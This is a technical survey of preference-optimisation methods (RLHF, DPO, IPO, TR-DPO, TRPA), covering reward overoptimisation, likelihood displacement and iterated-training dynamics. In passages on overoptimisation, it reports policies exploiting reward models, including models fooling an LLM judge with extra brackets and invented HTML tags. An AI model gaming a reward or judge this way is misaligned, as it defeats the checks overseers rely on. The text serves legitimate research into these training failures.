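Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In the first round, gold scores turned negative once KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, they stayed positive even at high KL, as long as each round restarted from the initial model. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, as the formula would suggest.

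Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse. Once such a policy had overoptimised, it didn't recover. Its entropy fell, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues tested only PPO, but iterative DPO also continues from the previous model, so damage from a bad early round could persist there too.

### DPO-type methods follow a similar curve

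DPO can still over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

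For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint often performed best a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes.

Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the DPO win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about as well. The fit therefore confirms that the win rate peaks, but it doesn't show that DPO behaves like PPO in particular.

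The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation, probably because its loss, (β × gap − 1)², is lowest when the gap between the two log ratios is 1/β (10 nats at β = 0.1) and rises if the gap grows further. The DPO loss uses the same gap but has no minimum. Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so developers need a separate test of quality to know when to stop training.

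The cause may differ from that in PPO, where the reward model keeps scoring new answers and the policy can exploit its mistakes. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and its loss doesn't directly depend on the probability of any other answer. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and two contradictory pairs, one in which A is preferred to B and one in which B is preferred to A. If A and B start out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each 1% and puts 98% on C, which nobody rated. Iterative DPO has some protection, because C would appear in the next round's samples and a verifier could reject it.

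### The claim about collapse and narrow reasoning

Rao and colleagues cite two papers for policy collapse and narrow reasoning paths, Gao and colleagues' study and *The Alignment Ceiling* by Lambert and Calandra (2023), but neither supports the claim.

Gao and colleagues did not train a policy on best-of-N answers, nor did they measure reasoning or the diversity of solutions. In their PPO runs, the gold reward fell smoothly while the proxy reward kept rising. The optimiser was working as intended on a faulty reward, which is a different problem from instability caused by overly large updates.

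In the position paper *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra argue that developers build the reward model, the policy training and the final evaluation separately, so a rising reward need not mean a better model. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They cite Gao and colleagues on overoptimisation, and other researchers on reduced output diversity.

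In their main text, Rao and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues for a narrower claim, that aggressive best-of-N sampling makes reward hacking worse. Gao and colleagues' 2022 results support this for learned reward models and give some support to the concern about verifier errors. But a reward model ranks every answer, so a larger N can select answers that it overrates more and more. A right-or-wrong verifier doesn't have this effect on a single problem, because all accepted answers tie. Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 results on DPO-type methods would be a better citation for the danger of drifting too far, though their experiments didn't vary N.

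Ackermann and colleagues recorded a collapse in accuracy in an experiment that separates the effect of the reward from that of the KL penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, with rewards from either a rule that checked the final answer and its format or a language model that was given the correct answer and judged correctness. Before training, the Qwen model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

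| Restraint on the policy | Rule-based reward | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The paper's own method, gradient regularisation, penalises large gradients to steer training towards flat optima. Unrestrained models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. With the rule-based reward, the unrestrained model did as well as the one with a KL penalty. In three runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty even lowered accuracy under the rule-based reward, from 52.1% to 44.2%, but raised it slightly under the judge, from 20.7% to 24.2%.

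## DPO runs in which the preferred answer became less likely

DPO can make preferred answers less likely even when every label is right. The loss falls when the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities widens, and this can happen while both answers become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and defines it as the preferred answers' average log-probability ending up lower than it started although training has reduced the loss.

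### How the loss falls along with the winner

Let h be the gap between the two log ratios, log [π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log [π(l)/π_ref(l)]. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇loss = −β σ(−βh) [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

Each training step therefore pushes log π(w) up and log π(l) down with equal weight, which is β/2 at the start.

Suppose the winner in the clip problem is "halve 48, add 24 to 48" and the loser is "halve 48 and stop". Both start by halving, so the probability of halving cancels out of the gap and the loss on this pair doesn't keep it from falling. If updates from other pairs lower that probability from 70% to 20%, while the probability of adding after halving rises from 57% to 95%, the winner's log-probability falls from −0.92 to −1.66 and the loser's from −1.20 to −4.61. Measured relative to the starting model, the gap grows from 0 to 2.66 nats, and at β = 1 the loss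 drops from 0.69 to 0.07.

The two answers have lost half of all the probability between them, and other answers must have gained it. Here are two possibilities:

| Trajectory | Reference policy | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve and add (winner) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Multiply by 1.5 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Halve and stop (loser) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Double and add (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
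| Share of correct answers | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

The loss on this pair is the same in both. Razin and colleagues would call outcome A benign and outcome B catastrophic.

### Why an update can pull the winner down

The winner can fall even on its own pair, because both answers depend on the same network weights. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out what one small step does. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Up to a common positive factor, the step changes

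log π(w) by ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

log π(l) by g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The winner's log-probability falls if the loser's gradient points in a similar direction and is enough longer. If the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 2, and their cosine is 0.8, the winner's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the loser's by −2.4, so the gap still grows by 1.8. When Jian and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the winner's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, and the expression for the winner's change went from positive to negative.

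Part of the reason is the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. The push on a token's own score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token in the preferred answer with probability 0.99 gets an upward push of 0.01, while a token in the rejected answer with probability 0.05 gets a downward push of 0.95. This imbalance grows as training makes the preferred tokens more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

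Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe the loser's gradient as growing without limit as its probability approaches zero. That is true of the derivative with respect to the probability, but the derivative with respect to the token's logit never exceeds 1, so the imbalance between the loser's and winner's gradients exists but is bounded. They also trained a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible answers. The winners' probabilities rose at first and then fell, while two answers that appeared in no pair became more likely. The effect was mild when winners and losers both started fairly likely, as they do when freshly sampled from the model.

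Mathematics seems especially prone to this. Right and wrong solutions to a problem share many calculations and symbols. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers were much more closely aligned on mathematics problems than on film reviews or chat, and that the rejected answer's gradient was consistently larger.

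The lost probability tends to go to the tokens that are already most likely. Pushing down an unlikely token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, pushing down the third raises the first token's score more than twice as much as the second's. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with identifying this "squeezing effect" in DPO.

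Jian and colleagues saw something similar with the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 responses, used five correct ones as winners and five incorrect ones as losers, and left out the model's most probable response. DPO made the winners more likely and the losers less likely, as intended, but the omitted response also became more likely.

### "No" preferred to "Never"

Razin and colleagues studied a simple case in which each answer was one token. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

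| Model | Winner / loser | Winner's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | No, Never, Maybe, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |

In their explanation, a model scores each token by comparing the token's stored vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. As a simplified example, suppose each vector is a single number measuring negativity, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is 1 − 2 = −1, and a step of that size lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and of "No" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

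These preferred answers started with probabilities between 0.65 and 0.99, so this failure differs from the one Rao and colleagues attribute to learning from answers the model almost never gives.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Add up the model's internal vectors over all positions of the winner to get H_w, and do the same for the loser to get H_l. Then

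CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The CHES score restates the one-step condition using internal vectors instead of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. In tests on two chat datasets, the pairs were sorted by score, and models were trained separately on five groups of 512 pairs. The groups' ranking by CHES exactly matched their ranking by severity of displacement, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted displacement.

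That last result matters for PACE, which deliberately pairs similar answers, because similar wording alone doesn't show that its winners are at risk of becoming less likely. The length of the loser may matter more. Pairs with high CHES scores often had a loser longer than the winner, because nearly all the internal vectors point in broadly similar directions and a longer answer adds up more of them.

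### Safety training that made models less safe

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. But the models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and a reward model ranked them.

On the training requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. Reducing the probability of one refusal also reduced the probability of the other, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

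Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in the preferred answer's probability and raised refusal rates. Adding a term that rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers, and both kinds caused the drop. A right-or-wrong verifier never produces either kind of pair, because it always marks one answer correct and the other incorrect, so the mathematics results are less dramatic.

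### Adding a term for the winner

The term is a negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues add it to the DPO loss after dividing it by the winner's length:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(w)/|w|

With α = 1 and a 100-token winner, the NLL term pushes log π(w) up with a constant weight of 0.01. DPO's push starts at 0.05 when β = 0.1 and drops below 0.01 once the gap exceeds about 22 nats. The NLL term is therefore weaker at first, but it keeps acting on pairs the model has already learned to separate.

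On GSM8K, the winners' log-probability rose during training with the term and fell without it. The drop was larger if the model had first been fine-tuned on those same winners, which fits the explanation above, since fine-tuning leaves the winners' tokens closer to certain. Accuracy after one round was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. Plain DPO therefore improved on the initial 55.6% but did worse than imitating the winners without using the losers, which gave 65.2%.

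Xiong and colleagues got the opposite result with their mathematics agents. In the third round, the average log-probabilities of winner and loser were −126 and −222 with the NLL term, and −166 and −350 without it. The term had kept the winners more likely, but accuracy was lower:

| Starting model and training | Test | DPO | DPO with NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, one round | GSM8K | 61.8% | 73.1% |
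| Gemma-1.1-7B, 100 steps of fine-tuning, one round | GSM8K | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, 100 steps of fine-tuning, one round | MATH | 27.9% | 30.1% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, full fine-tuning, three rounds | GSM8K | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, full fine-tuning, three rounds | MATH | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, fixed samples | Seven benchmarks | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fixed samples | Seven benchmarks | 45.6% | 45.7% |
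| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fixed samples | Seven benchmarks | 29.7% | 29.5% |

The last three rows come from Oh and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues attribute their own results to how well the model had already learned the task. They say a model with little practice benefits from imitating correct solutions, but they suspect the term makes a well-trained model's answers less varied, which hurts later rounds. The log-probabilities aren't enough to confirm this or rule it out, because by the third round each run had generated its own training answers, so the two averages were taken over different texts.

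Prior practice can't fully explain the results. Qwen3-4B-Base had no special mathematics fine-tuning, and the term raised its GSM8K score from 85.1% to 88.6% but lowered its score on the harder MATH500 from 69.4% to 64.7%. Imitation may be enough for easy problems but interfere with solving harder ones.

Keeping the preferred answer likely doesn't guarantee better answers. DPOP, which penalises the model if that answer falls below its probability under the reference model, was just as uneven. In Oh and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.2% with DPOP, higher than with plain DPO, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 29.6% before training to 25.0%.

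### When one answer always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why β sets no limit on the gap between winner and loser when the same answer always wins. Suppose raters prefer w to l in a share p of comparisons. The average DPO loss is lowest when σ(βh) = p, so the best gap is

h = (1/β) log [p/(1 − p)]

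At β = 0.1 this is 14 nats for p = 0.8, 46 nats for p = 0.99 and infinite for p = 1.

Sparse data can produce the same problem when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer w, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and the data will then look as if everyone prefers it. In a simulation with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair, DPO moved all the probability to the answer that won both its comparisons, at every β tested. Training a separate reward model offers some protection, because developers regularise it and its scores stay finite.

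When a verifier labels the pairs, p is always 1. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the KL-penalised objective has its optimum at a finite gap of 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. But DPO uses only which answer won, and under the Bradley–Terry model a certain win implies an infinite difference in reward. The argument therefore applies to every pair in iterative DPO on checked answers.

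It matters less in practice, because training stops after a few passes, long before the gap becomes infinite. An infinite gap would also leave the wrong answer with no probability, which is what developers want if the label is right. If the label is wrong, such a gap would do real damage, because β then doesn't limit how far the model will favour a lucky guess over a sound attempt.

The argument also says nothing about whether the winner rises or falls, because the comparisons leave the probability of unrated answers open.

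Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as an alternative, which gives the gap a finite target so that β has an effect again. The target is 1/(2β) in their paper, but the summarisation experiments used 1/β, which happens to match the optimum for a reward of 0 or 1. Like DPO's loss, the IPO loss depends only on the gap, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

### Changing the loss

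Several newer methods push down the loser's probability less strongly. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the loser's log ratio by a factor slightly below 1. In 71% of the chat pairs they tested, g_w·g_l was positive, so pushing the loser down less leaves the winner more likely. This usually narrows the gap between winner and loser, so they recommend a factor close to 1. DPO-Shift scored better than DPO on a chat benchmark.

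One of their examples of overly similar answers has "Female." as both the preferred and the rejected answer. That pair is harmless under plain DPO because the two gradients are identical and cancel. The risk comes from answers that are similar but not identical.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible answer or only those in the training pairs. When it covers only those in the pairs, and some answer outside them has at least as high a reward, the best policy cuts both winner and loser to at most 37% of their reference probabilities. This limit is 1/e, the value of t that minimizes t log t, the function that defines KL divergence.

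Pipano and colleagues' replacement, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. In effect, it divides β by each answer's probability relative to the reference policy, so an answer that has become half as likely gets twice the β. This also roughly limits the update. The loss stops raising the winner's probability once it reaches e (about 2.7) times its reference value, and at β = 0.1 a pair has almost no effect once the loser has dropped to about 3% of its reference probability. A winner that started with a probability of one in a thousand could therefore gain little from its own pair. SquaredPO reduced displacement on a summarisation task and performed about as well as DPO, but it was not tested on mathematics.

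Oh and colleagues provide the best evidence that lowering the probability of rejected answers can damage a model. They used a fixed set of samples and an objective simpler than DPO that raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones. In a long run, the correct answers' log-probabilities fell continuously, and accuracy on MATH500 dropped clearly after about 14,000 steps. Their remedy extrapolates from the reference policy through the current one to estimate where training is heading. If it predicts that an incorrect answer will become very unlikely, it reduces that answer's weight in advance.

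On Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised average accuracy from 46.3% to 51.8%. Applying it only to incorrect answers gave 47.9%. When it was applied only to correct answers, accuracy collapsed from 38.8% before training to 18.6%, because the correct answers were already losing probability and the method therefore gave them less and less weight. A KL penalty gave 48.4%, and lowering the learning rate faster gave 42.7%.

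*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* gives a reason to be cautious about new losses in general. It cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple comparisons. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that, on chat data, its method, MixDPO, beat both DPOP and DPO with an NLL term. Unlike Razin and colleagues' filter, MixDPO keeps the difficult pairs.

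### When a falling winner is harmless

Any change from the reference policy lowers the average log-probability of answers drawn from that policy. This is because the average of log [π/π_ref] over those answers equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two policies differ. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes work that concludes from this that DPO must make preferred answers less likely.

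That conclusion goes too far, because winners are not a random sample of the reference policy's answers. When training raised the share of correct answers in the clip problem from 50% to 80%, the average log ratio was −0.24 over all those answers but +0.45 over the correct ones. The identity is more relevant to pairs of nearly equal quality, such as two refusals, where the winner is close to a random draw.

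A large fall in the preferred answer's log-probability can also come from very few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds displacement concentrated on outlier tokens. If one token in a 300-token answer goes from a probability of 0.1 to 0.0001, perhaps because the model stopped using an odd phrase, the log-probability of the whole answer falls by 6.9 nats, even if the other 299 tokens are as likely as before.

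Whether displacement does harm depends on the quality of the answers that gain probability. For a mathematics problem, moving probability from one correct solution to another doesn't reduce accuracy, though it can reduce variety. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general chat training, since DPO has improved many models there. Even Pang and colleagues' plain DPO run gained six points while its preferred answers became less likely.

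Neither the loss nor the preferred answer's log-probability can distinguish these cases from the harmful ones. In the safety experiment, the loss fell as it should, and the damage appeared only in the models' responses when they were given the unsafe requests again.

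## TR-DPO and TRPA: trust regions inside preference optimisation

Besides changing the loss, one can restrain DPO by keeping each update close to a recent version of the model, as TRPO and PPO try to do. TR-DPO updates the reference policy during training to keep it near the current model. TRPA samples new answers and penalises the model for moving away from the policy that generated them.

### How TR-DPO moves the reference

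TR-DPO comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. It runs ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs, with one of two rules for the reference policy. The soft update blends in the current weights after every training step:

reference weights ← α × current weights + (1 − α) × previous reference weights

The hard update copies the whole model at fixed intervals:

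reference weights ← current weights, every τ steps

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. At α = 0.6, a value that worked well in several experiments, the original model's share of the reference drops to about 0.01% within ten steps.

Gorbatovski and colleagues want to stop training from moving probability from both answers in a pair to answers that nobody rated. As the gap h between the two answers' log ratios grows, the pair's weight, σ(−βh), shrinks and the loss surface flattens. They suspect that this flatness makes the decline hard to reverse once both answers have begun to lose probability. Copying the current model into the reference resets h to zero, which restores the weight to one half and the curvature to its starting value.

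One test compared DPO with TR-DPO on a tiny network that could produce nine trajectories, only two of which formed a preference pair. Across 100 runs, DPO moved some of the probability to the seven unrated trajectories. Both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those seven and raised that of the preferred trajectory.

The explanation has two problems. First, the reference affects only the weight on each pair's gradient. The gradient's direction, ∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l), is the same for any reference, so a reset can't by itself make the preferred response's probability rise if it was falling. Second, the flattening looks mild on a real task. In the plotted runs at β = 0.05, the average weight stayed at about 0.43 or higher, even for ordinary DPO. At a weight of 0.43, the σ(1 − σ) factor in the curvature is 0.245, against 0.25 at the start, though the average may hide some pairs that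 flattened much more.

Resetting the reference model changes how much weight each pair gets. Ordinary DPO gives less weight to a new pair if training on earlier pairs has already led the model to favour its winning response. Just after a reset, that pair gets the same weight as any other.

### Large gains on chat, and some failures

The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard. "Base" is a model fine-tuned only on example conversations, and "Instruct" is Meta's chat model.

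| Method | AlpacaEval, Base | Arena-Hard, Base | AlpacaEval, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| TR-DPO, α = 0.8 | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, τ = 32 | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 17.8% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| TR-IPO, α = 0.8 | 29.5% | 19.4% | 43.6% | 33.8% |
| TR-IPO, τ = 32 | 28.1% | 21.1% | 42.6% | 34.5% |

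The DPO and IPO figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up the team replicated. The TR-DPO settings were the best of thirteen that the team tried on AlpacaEval itself. The comparison therefore favours TR-DPO somewhat, but a nine-point gain is too large to be explained by picking the luckiest run.

The gains didn't extend to mathematics. On a small set of GSM8K questions, the Base model scored 78.0% after DPO and 74.2% or 72.0% after TR-DPO.

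The best evidence about overoptimisation comes from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on dialogue. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β and had GPT-4 grade the answers for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same at low KL divergence from the original model. As KL increased, DPO's scores fell first, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. At equal KL, both the chosen and the rejected texts were more probable under TR-DPO than under DPO, so less probability had moved to other texts.

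The best speed for updating the reference model varied a lot. On Llama, faster updates worked better until training broke down at α = 0.9 or with τ below 16. On a Reddit summarisation task, Pythia with α = 0.8 lost 75.4% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO and won 19.0%.

How close the reference stays to the model doesn't explain the results either. Blending at α = 0.1 keeps the reference about nine steps behind on average and gave Llama a win rate of 17.2%. Replacing the reference every 16 steps keeps it about eight steps behind on average and gave a win rate of 26.4%.

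The Reddit results with τ = 512 are also odd because the reference changed only once. Training consisted of one pass over 73,396 pairs in batches of 128, or about 573 steps, so the change came some 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate had nearly decayed to zero. Yet the 6.9-billion-parameter model won 49.4% of comparisons with DPO and lost 41.0%. It is hard to see how one late reset could produce that gap, so some of it may come from other differences between the runs.

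### A region with a moving centre

Gorbatovski and colleagues say only that their method resembles trust-region optimisation, and the resemblance is loose. TRPO measures each step from the behaviour policy, which generated the data, whereas TR-DPO trains on fixed preference pairs, so its reference moves steadily away from whatever model generated them. TR-DPO also doesn't limit the size of its steps or check them. At the same β, it usually ends up further from the original model than DPO does. The team accepts this because they consider drift harmless if quality keeps improving.

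TR-DPO therefore gives the policy a nearby reference and more freedom to drift. Resets have also helped in other experiments, including those with the mathematics agents described earlier.

### How TRPA works

TRPA is closer to TRPO. Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, designed it for reasoning problems with checkable answers. One cycle goes like this:

1. The current policy, π_old, writes eight answers to each problem.
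2. Fixed rules sort them into four levels: correct and well formatted; well formatted but wrong; acceptable in format but with incomplete or illogical reasoning; and badly formatted.
3. Any two answers to the same problem at different levels can form a preference pair.
4. The trainer takes several gradient steps on the pairs and then samples again.

The loss for a pair is

−log σ( β_w log [π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β_w log [π(l)/π_ref(l)] ) + λ KL(π_old ‖ π)

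The part before the plus sign is the DPO loss, except that β_w is several times larger when the winner is fully correct. Those pairs therefore start with more weight than pairs where a well-formatted wrong answer beats a badly formatted one. GRPO would learn nothing from a group of eight answers that all share the same level, but TRPA raises their probability if they are correct and lowers it otherwise.

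The KL term measures distance from the policy that produced the samples, as TRPO does. But it's a penalty, so a large enough improvement in the preference loss can outweigh it. It also has no effect on the first step on each batch, because its gradient is zero when π and π_old are identical.

### The improvement guarantee

Su and colleagues claim that TRPA guarantees steady improvement. Their theorem has the same form as the TRPO bound:

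L_new(new) ≤ L_old(new) + 4(U + 2 log 2) × √KL_max

L_old(new) is the new policy's preference loss on pairs drawn from the old policy, and L_new(new) is its loss on pairs drawn from the new policy. KL_max is the largest divergence between the two policies on any prompt. U is the largest mismatch between the true preference probabilities and those the new policy implies. Lowering the right-hand side guarantees a lower preference loss, but it does not guarantee higher accuracy.

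TRPA replaces the √KL in this bound with KL, because the slope of √KL becomes infinite as KL approaches zero. Su and colleagues say that the guarantee still holds, but in general it doesn't. At a KL of 0.0001 nats, √KL is 0.01, so the substitution makes the penalty a hundred times smaller unless λ rises to compensate.

Keeping the square root would have stopped training. A small step can lower the preference loss by at most about 4β times the total variation, while the penalty is at least 7.8 times that variation. With β = 0.1, the penalty is therefore at least about twenty times the possible gain. As with TRPO, the theorem supports the general form of the method but gives little guidance on how large a step is safe.

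Su and colleagues also argue that online DPO, which trains on fresh samples without the KL term, optimises towards the wrong target. This argument holds only if preferences are sometimes uncertain. When fixed rules decide preferences, a correct answer always beats a wrong one, so the term that separates their ideal loss from online DPO's is zero.

### Logic puzzles and mathematics

The main test used puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M for 7,200 steps on 4,500 puzzles, each with three to seven people. The table includes Logic-RL, an earlier method with rule-based rewards that used the same amount of data.

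| Model | Average, 2 to 8 people | 8 people (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.1% | 1% |
| Logic-RL | 88.9% | 67% |
| TRPA | 93.8% | 86% |

In the TRPA paper's own comparison, TRPA also beat GRPO. But it did worse than GRPO when every pair had the same β, even with the KL term kept. Its advantage therefore depended on the extra weight for correct winners, not on the trust region alone.

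The evidence on stability is no clearer. Su and colleagues saw large swings in entropy with GRPO but not with TRPA. Entropy was also steady with online DPO, which has no KL term. Late in training, entropy was very low under both preference methods, between 0.01 and 0.1, but the TRPA model still solved most of the unseen eight-person puzzles.

Training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems raised its average over five benchmarks from 57% to 63%. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, its score rose from 43% to 57%, a difference of about four problems. On MATH 500, it gained one point.

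### Winners and losers that rise together

On three-person puzzles, Su and colleagues tracked log [π/π_ref] for winning and losing responses. Both rose until about step 1,600, after which the losers' ratio fell while the winners' kept rising. They attribute the separation to fresh sampling, and say that TRPA naturally avoids both probabilities moving together.

Fresh sampling can also explain the early rise. The average of log [π/π_ref] over answers drawn from the current policy is the KL divergence from the reference, which grows as the policy drifts. While the model still gets many puzzles wrong, winners and losers are both typical of what it writes, so both ratios should rise. Once it solves nearly all of them, the few remaining losers are unusual answers. Any method that trains a model on its own samples might show the same pattern.

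The curves also cover different texts at each step, so they can't tell us whether a particular correct answer became less likely.

### What happens when outputs feed back

Over many rounds, a moving reference can let the model drift without limit. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. They worked mainly with IPO, whose best policy has a simple formula:

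next policy ∝ reference × exp(b × average win rate)

An answer's average win rate is its chance of beating an opponent drawn from the sampled answers. The parameter b is 1/β, so a larger b means a weaker KL penalty. In the loop, the next reference combines the current policy, with weight α, and the original model, with weight 1 − α. A fraction s of the sampled answers comes from the current policy.

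Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model gives each a probability of 50%. A's average win rate is always 0.1 higher than B's. With b = 10, or β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of A by e. If the reference never moves (α = 0), A's probability settles at 73%. With α = 0.5 it settles at 88%, and with α = 0.9 at 99.995%. With α = 1, B's probability falls toward zero, even though 40% of people prefer it. DPO's effect on the log-odds would be about four times as large, because its optimum depends on log(0.6/0.4), which is 0.41, instead of 0.1.

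Chen and colleagues proved these results for IPO:

| Preferences | Condition | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers in a cycle, each beating the next with probability ½ + a | α² + a²b²s²/3 > 1 | Oscillates without settling |
| Any | α + (bs/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1 | Converges to one policy from any start |
| Strict ranking | α = 1 | All probability goes to the top answer |
| Strict ranking | α < 1, large bs/(1 − α) | Nearly all probability goes to the top answer |

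P is the matrix of pairwise win probabilities, and the spectral norm ‖P − ½‖ measures how far those probabilities are from even. A strict ranking here also requires that preferences not weaken as answers get further apart in the order.

For a cycle with a = 0.1 and all samples from the current policy, the loop with a fixed reference is guaranteed to converge when β is above about 0.087 and to oscillate when β is below about 0.058. With α = 0.9, it oscillates when β is below about 0.13, and with α = 1, it oscillates at every β. The remedies are to keep some weight on the original model, mix in answers from elsewhere, or strengthen the KL penalty.

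DPO has a similar convergence condition, but it's far too strict to use. It depends on the square of the smallest sampling probability of any answer. With only four answers, a fixed reference and half of the samples drawn uniformly, it requires β above 128. A language model has vastly more possible answers, many with almost no probability, so it would need a far larger β.

### Simulated policies, and the case of a verifier

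Chen and colleagues tested the theory on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They took four answers per prompt and compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or verbosity. This produced 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. They then ran the formulas for 3,000 rounds without training any language model.

For IPO, a larger α or a larger product bs strengthened oscillations on the cyclic tables and pushed entropy towards zero on the ranked ones. For DPO, α had little effect on the oscillations. When s was varied separately, more sampling from the current policy slightly raised the final entropy for both methods, although under the paper's general account it should speed up the collapse.

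The paper presents its α as a model of TR-DPO's moving reference, but in its analysis the original model keeps a permanent share of the reference whenever α is below 1. TR-DPO's soft update blends with the previous reference, so the original's share disappears over repeated updates at any α above zero. In the long run, TR-DPO is therefore closer to the α = 1 case, with s = 0 because its pairs are fixed. It could collapse onto one answer but wouldn't oscillate by this mechanism. However, the actual TR-DPO runs were short, with about 14 resets for Llama at τ = 32, and the theory assumes that training reaches the best policy in every round.

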